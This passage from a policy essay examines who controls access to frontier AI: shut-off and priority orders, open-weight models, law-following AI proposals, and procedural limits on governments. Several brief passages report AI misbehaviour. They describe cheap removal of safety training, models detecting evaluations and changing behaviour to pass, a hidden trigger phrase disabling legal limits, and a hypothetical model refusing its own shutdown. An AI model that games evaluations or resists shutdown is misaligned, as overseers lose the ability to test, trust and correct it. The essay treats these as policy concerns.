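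Britain has already increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in a year, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore see Britain's remaining weakness as mainly diplomatic, since money alone can't secure a promise of continued access to American models. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got closer access to American technology by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

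The other objection to dispersed control is misuse. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model in June, neither Anthropic nor Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have withdrawn it, however dangerous it turned out to be. Safeguards on such models are also easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

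Closed models aren't safe from misuse either. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can't see how people use it. The case for dispersal is therefore strongest for moderately capable models, such as those that could run a warehouse, and weakest for models that can find new ways to hack into a power grid.

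A government can also restrict the open-weight models that users would fall back on. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association writing for 179 founders and companies urged officials to preserve American access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American decisions could affect both the main supply and the backup of a country relying on such models.

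### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be loyal only within the law, no matter who is in charge, especially where a government uses them for surveillance, prosecution or imprisonment. It calls an agent that serves its boss whether or not the boss's orders are legal an *AI henchman*.

Their reasoning starts with the legal restraints on human officials. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and an official who breaks the law may face prison or a lawsuit. An AI agent doesn't fear these penalties. Their example is a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and he suffers permanent damage. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the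 state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the statute doesn't apply because the agent isn't a person. In the example, the state is immune and the medical staff did nothing wrong because they believed the note, so the prisoner gets no compensation.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds working precedents, such as Spanish investment funds, which can be sued although they aren't legal persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could then refuse to fund any government AI agent that hadn't passed a set test of whether it obeys the law. They don't take a firm position on whether private users should face the same requirement.

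Such a limit could make leased AI systems much harder to redirect. If soldiers ordered a robot fleet to help them close a parliament, the robots would refuse, as some human soldiers have. But the limit would do almost nothing against denial, which works through the account check rather than the model. A model that could refuse its own shutdown would be a far worse problem than denial.

Somebody also has to decide what the law requires. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions no judge would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive branch never reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch, so a law-following agent might refuse an order that the president had declared legal. It isn't settled whether Congress could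 require an agent to refuse such an order. Judges in the Anthropic cases disagreed about whether officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, and an AI agent would find that question at least as hard.

If every government agent followed the courts, a single judge's mistake could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over these agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country, partly modelled on the three-judge panels that hear certain election cases. A panel would make an eccentric ruling less likely, but it wouldn't help if the law itself were bad. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws on its own, and AI agents that followed the law would have obeyed the laws the cabinet then made.

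Existing law may also be poorly suited to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become damaging when AI agents do them at enormous speed and scale. Many offences depend on what the offender intended, which is hard to establish for an AI system.

Verification is probably the hardest problem. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent might learn to obey the law only when it is being tested, which she calls "performative compliance". She cites experiments in which models detected an evaluation and changed their behaviour to pass it. She also doubts that following the law is technically easier than following human values, because an agent that obeys only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while obeying its spirit requires moral judgements about what the law is for. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept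 that testing is difficult, and mention the danger of a hidden phrase that switches off the legal limits.

One enforcement idea in *Law-Following AI* could even strengthen the powers it is meant to limit. The idea is that chip makers could design chips to run only AI agents that an official or private body has certified as law-following. That body could then veto any agent that a user wanted to run on the chips, a power much like the remote controls that Sastry and colleagues warned about. (Cullen O'Keefe was a main contributor to both works.) A requirement that covered only the government's own agents would avoid most of this danger.

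For now this is a research programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars but no consensus.

### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a government or a company seems more likely to abuse the controls. Governments ordered some of the known shut-offs and companies chose others, but there are too few cases to show which is more common. A government can usually do more harm because it can imprison people as well as cut off their service, though a company may be tempted more often because it makes decisions about customers every day.

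The answer also depends on where you live, because for people outside the United States, public control can mean control by another country's public. Americans have some control over the Commerce Department through elections, but a Canadian who lost Fable 5 had no vote. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them an incentive to keep foreign customers connected, though the order overrode that incentive in June.

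People also disagree about whether rival companies would resist pressure together. If they wouldn't, one company's refusal only moves the work to a competitor, as happened when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Earlier, in 2006, *USA Today* reported that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, while larger rivals had complied. The newspaper later said it couldn't confirm that two of those rivals had done so. In 2007 and 2008 Yahoo fought a surveillance order before a secret court. It lost, and complied after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Its rivals couldn't support it publicly because the case was secret.

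Apple got much more help in 2016, when Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon all filed legal briefs supporting it. But this required little of them, since none had to give up a contract. An agreement between companies to refuse government work could also be illegal. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, and the Supreme Court later held that they had broken antitrust law. AI companies that refused surveillance work on principle would have a better defence than lawyers who wanted more money, but the legal risk might still deter them. Rivals seem likely to support one another in public arguments and then compete for the contract.

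The sides also disagree about whether emergencies need secret or immediate orders. If an AI model could help anyone break into a hospital's computers, a week of public hearings would give attackers time to use it. People dispute whether there was such an emergency in June. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask.

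Even in a real emergency, the need for speed is separate from the need for secrecy. A government can act first and justify its decision a few days later. It can also keep the details of a flaw secret while publishing the standard it uses to judge flaws. Secrecy is harder to justify for priority orders than for shut-offs, because customers notice when their service slows down, although the size of an order might reveal military plans.

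### Rules for shut-off and priority orders

Several people who disagree about who should hold the controls want similar limits on how governments use them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for treating frontier models as national security assets. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something like this days before the letter arrived. Amodei accepted that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but wanted protection against political favouritism. Sastry and colleagues suggest safeguards including judicial review, public reports, whistle-blower protection and a yearly review of technical thresholds.

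| Rule | Who proposes it | What it would probably have changed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Woodward and Rogoyski; Rozenshtein, through Congress | Lutnick would have had to restrict comparable models too, or explain the difference |
| Notice | Woodward and Rogoyski, as advance consultation with allies | Allied governments could have prepared, but a dangerous model might have stayed online longer |
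| Time limit | No prominent AI proposal, but common in emergency laws | Very little, because the order lasted only 18 days |
| Court review | Sastry and colleagues | A judge might have ruled on whether access to a model is an export |
| Reports to the legislature | Sastry and colleagues propose public reports | Congress could have had answers in days instead of at a hearing in July |
| Continuity for essential users | Woodward and Rogoyski | Allied governments could have kept Mythos 5 |
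| Separate military and civilian capacity | No prominent AI proposal | Nothing, because the order didn't take any capacity |

Published criteria would have made the biggest difference to the decision itself. A public standard with an outside assessor would have forced the government either to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well or to explain why Anthropic's model was worse. But criteria for AI go out of date quickly, and officials will always want a clause for unforeseen dangers. A court would have to stop them from using that clause routinely.

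Court review would require a change in the law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but those cases are slow and harder to win. The June order ended before a judge could rule on Legion's case.

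It would help if the government, rather than the customer, had to go to court. American law already requires this for emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents. The attorney general can start one without a court order but must apply to a judge within seven days. The same rule here would do little to hinder a government with a real emergency, because it could still act at once. Lutnick could have sent his letter on Friday 12 June, but he would have had to defend it before a judge by the following Friday.

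Time limits on government orders protect users less than they appear to. A 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order anyway, and would have saved Fable 5's users at most five days. Limits matter more for orders that officials would otherwise forget or prefer to keep. They work only if renewal requires somebody else's agreement, such as Parliament's for British emergency regulations, because otherwise the same official could sign a new order every two weeks.

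Reports to the legislature can't stop an order on their own, but a judge can check them, as Judge Lin did with Hegseth's letters to Congress. An American president must already report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, so a similar deadline for AI shut-offs wouldn't be an unusual burden.

Protecting essential users would have been easy in June, because the worry was about Fable 5 and only a small group of partners had Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that suppliers build systems in advance to keep national security agencies, critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries connected when everyone else loses access. The criteria for choosing these users would also need to be public, to keep the list from being used as leverage, as Lutnick's list could have been.

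With priority orders, protecting one user also makes the shortage worse for the rest. In the example of the cloud company with 100,000 chips, the company had to withdraw 30,000 from civilian customers who were using 90,000. If those customers share the loss equally, each loses a third of its chips. If hospitals and power companies use 15,000 of the 90,000 and keep them all, the others lose 40%. If half of the civilian capacity is protected as essential, the others lose two-thirds. The list of protected users therefore has to be short, although every industry will want to be on it.

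The best model for separating military from civilian capacity may be the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the Defense Department and in return can compete for its peacetime business. In August 2021 the department called up 18 airliners to help carry people evacuated from Afghanistan. A cloud company could similarly rent out 20,000 of its chips at a discount to customers who agree to lose them first. In the example, the customers using the other 70,000 would lose only a seventh of their computing power. They could plan for that loss, and the army would know in advance how many chips it could get.

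None of these rules would restrain an official who ignored them, so suppliers also need a reason to check that an order is valid. Congress could limit the Defense Production Act's protection against damages to seven days unless a judge confirmed the order. A cloud company's lawyers would then have to check for that confirmation before the company withheld a customer's chips for an eighth day.
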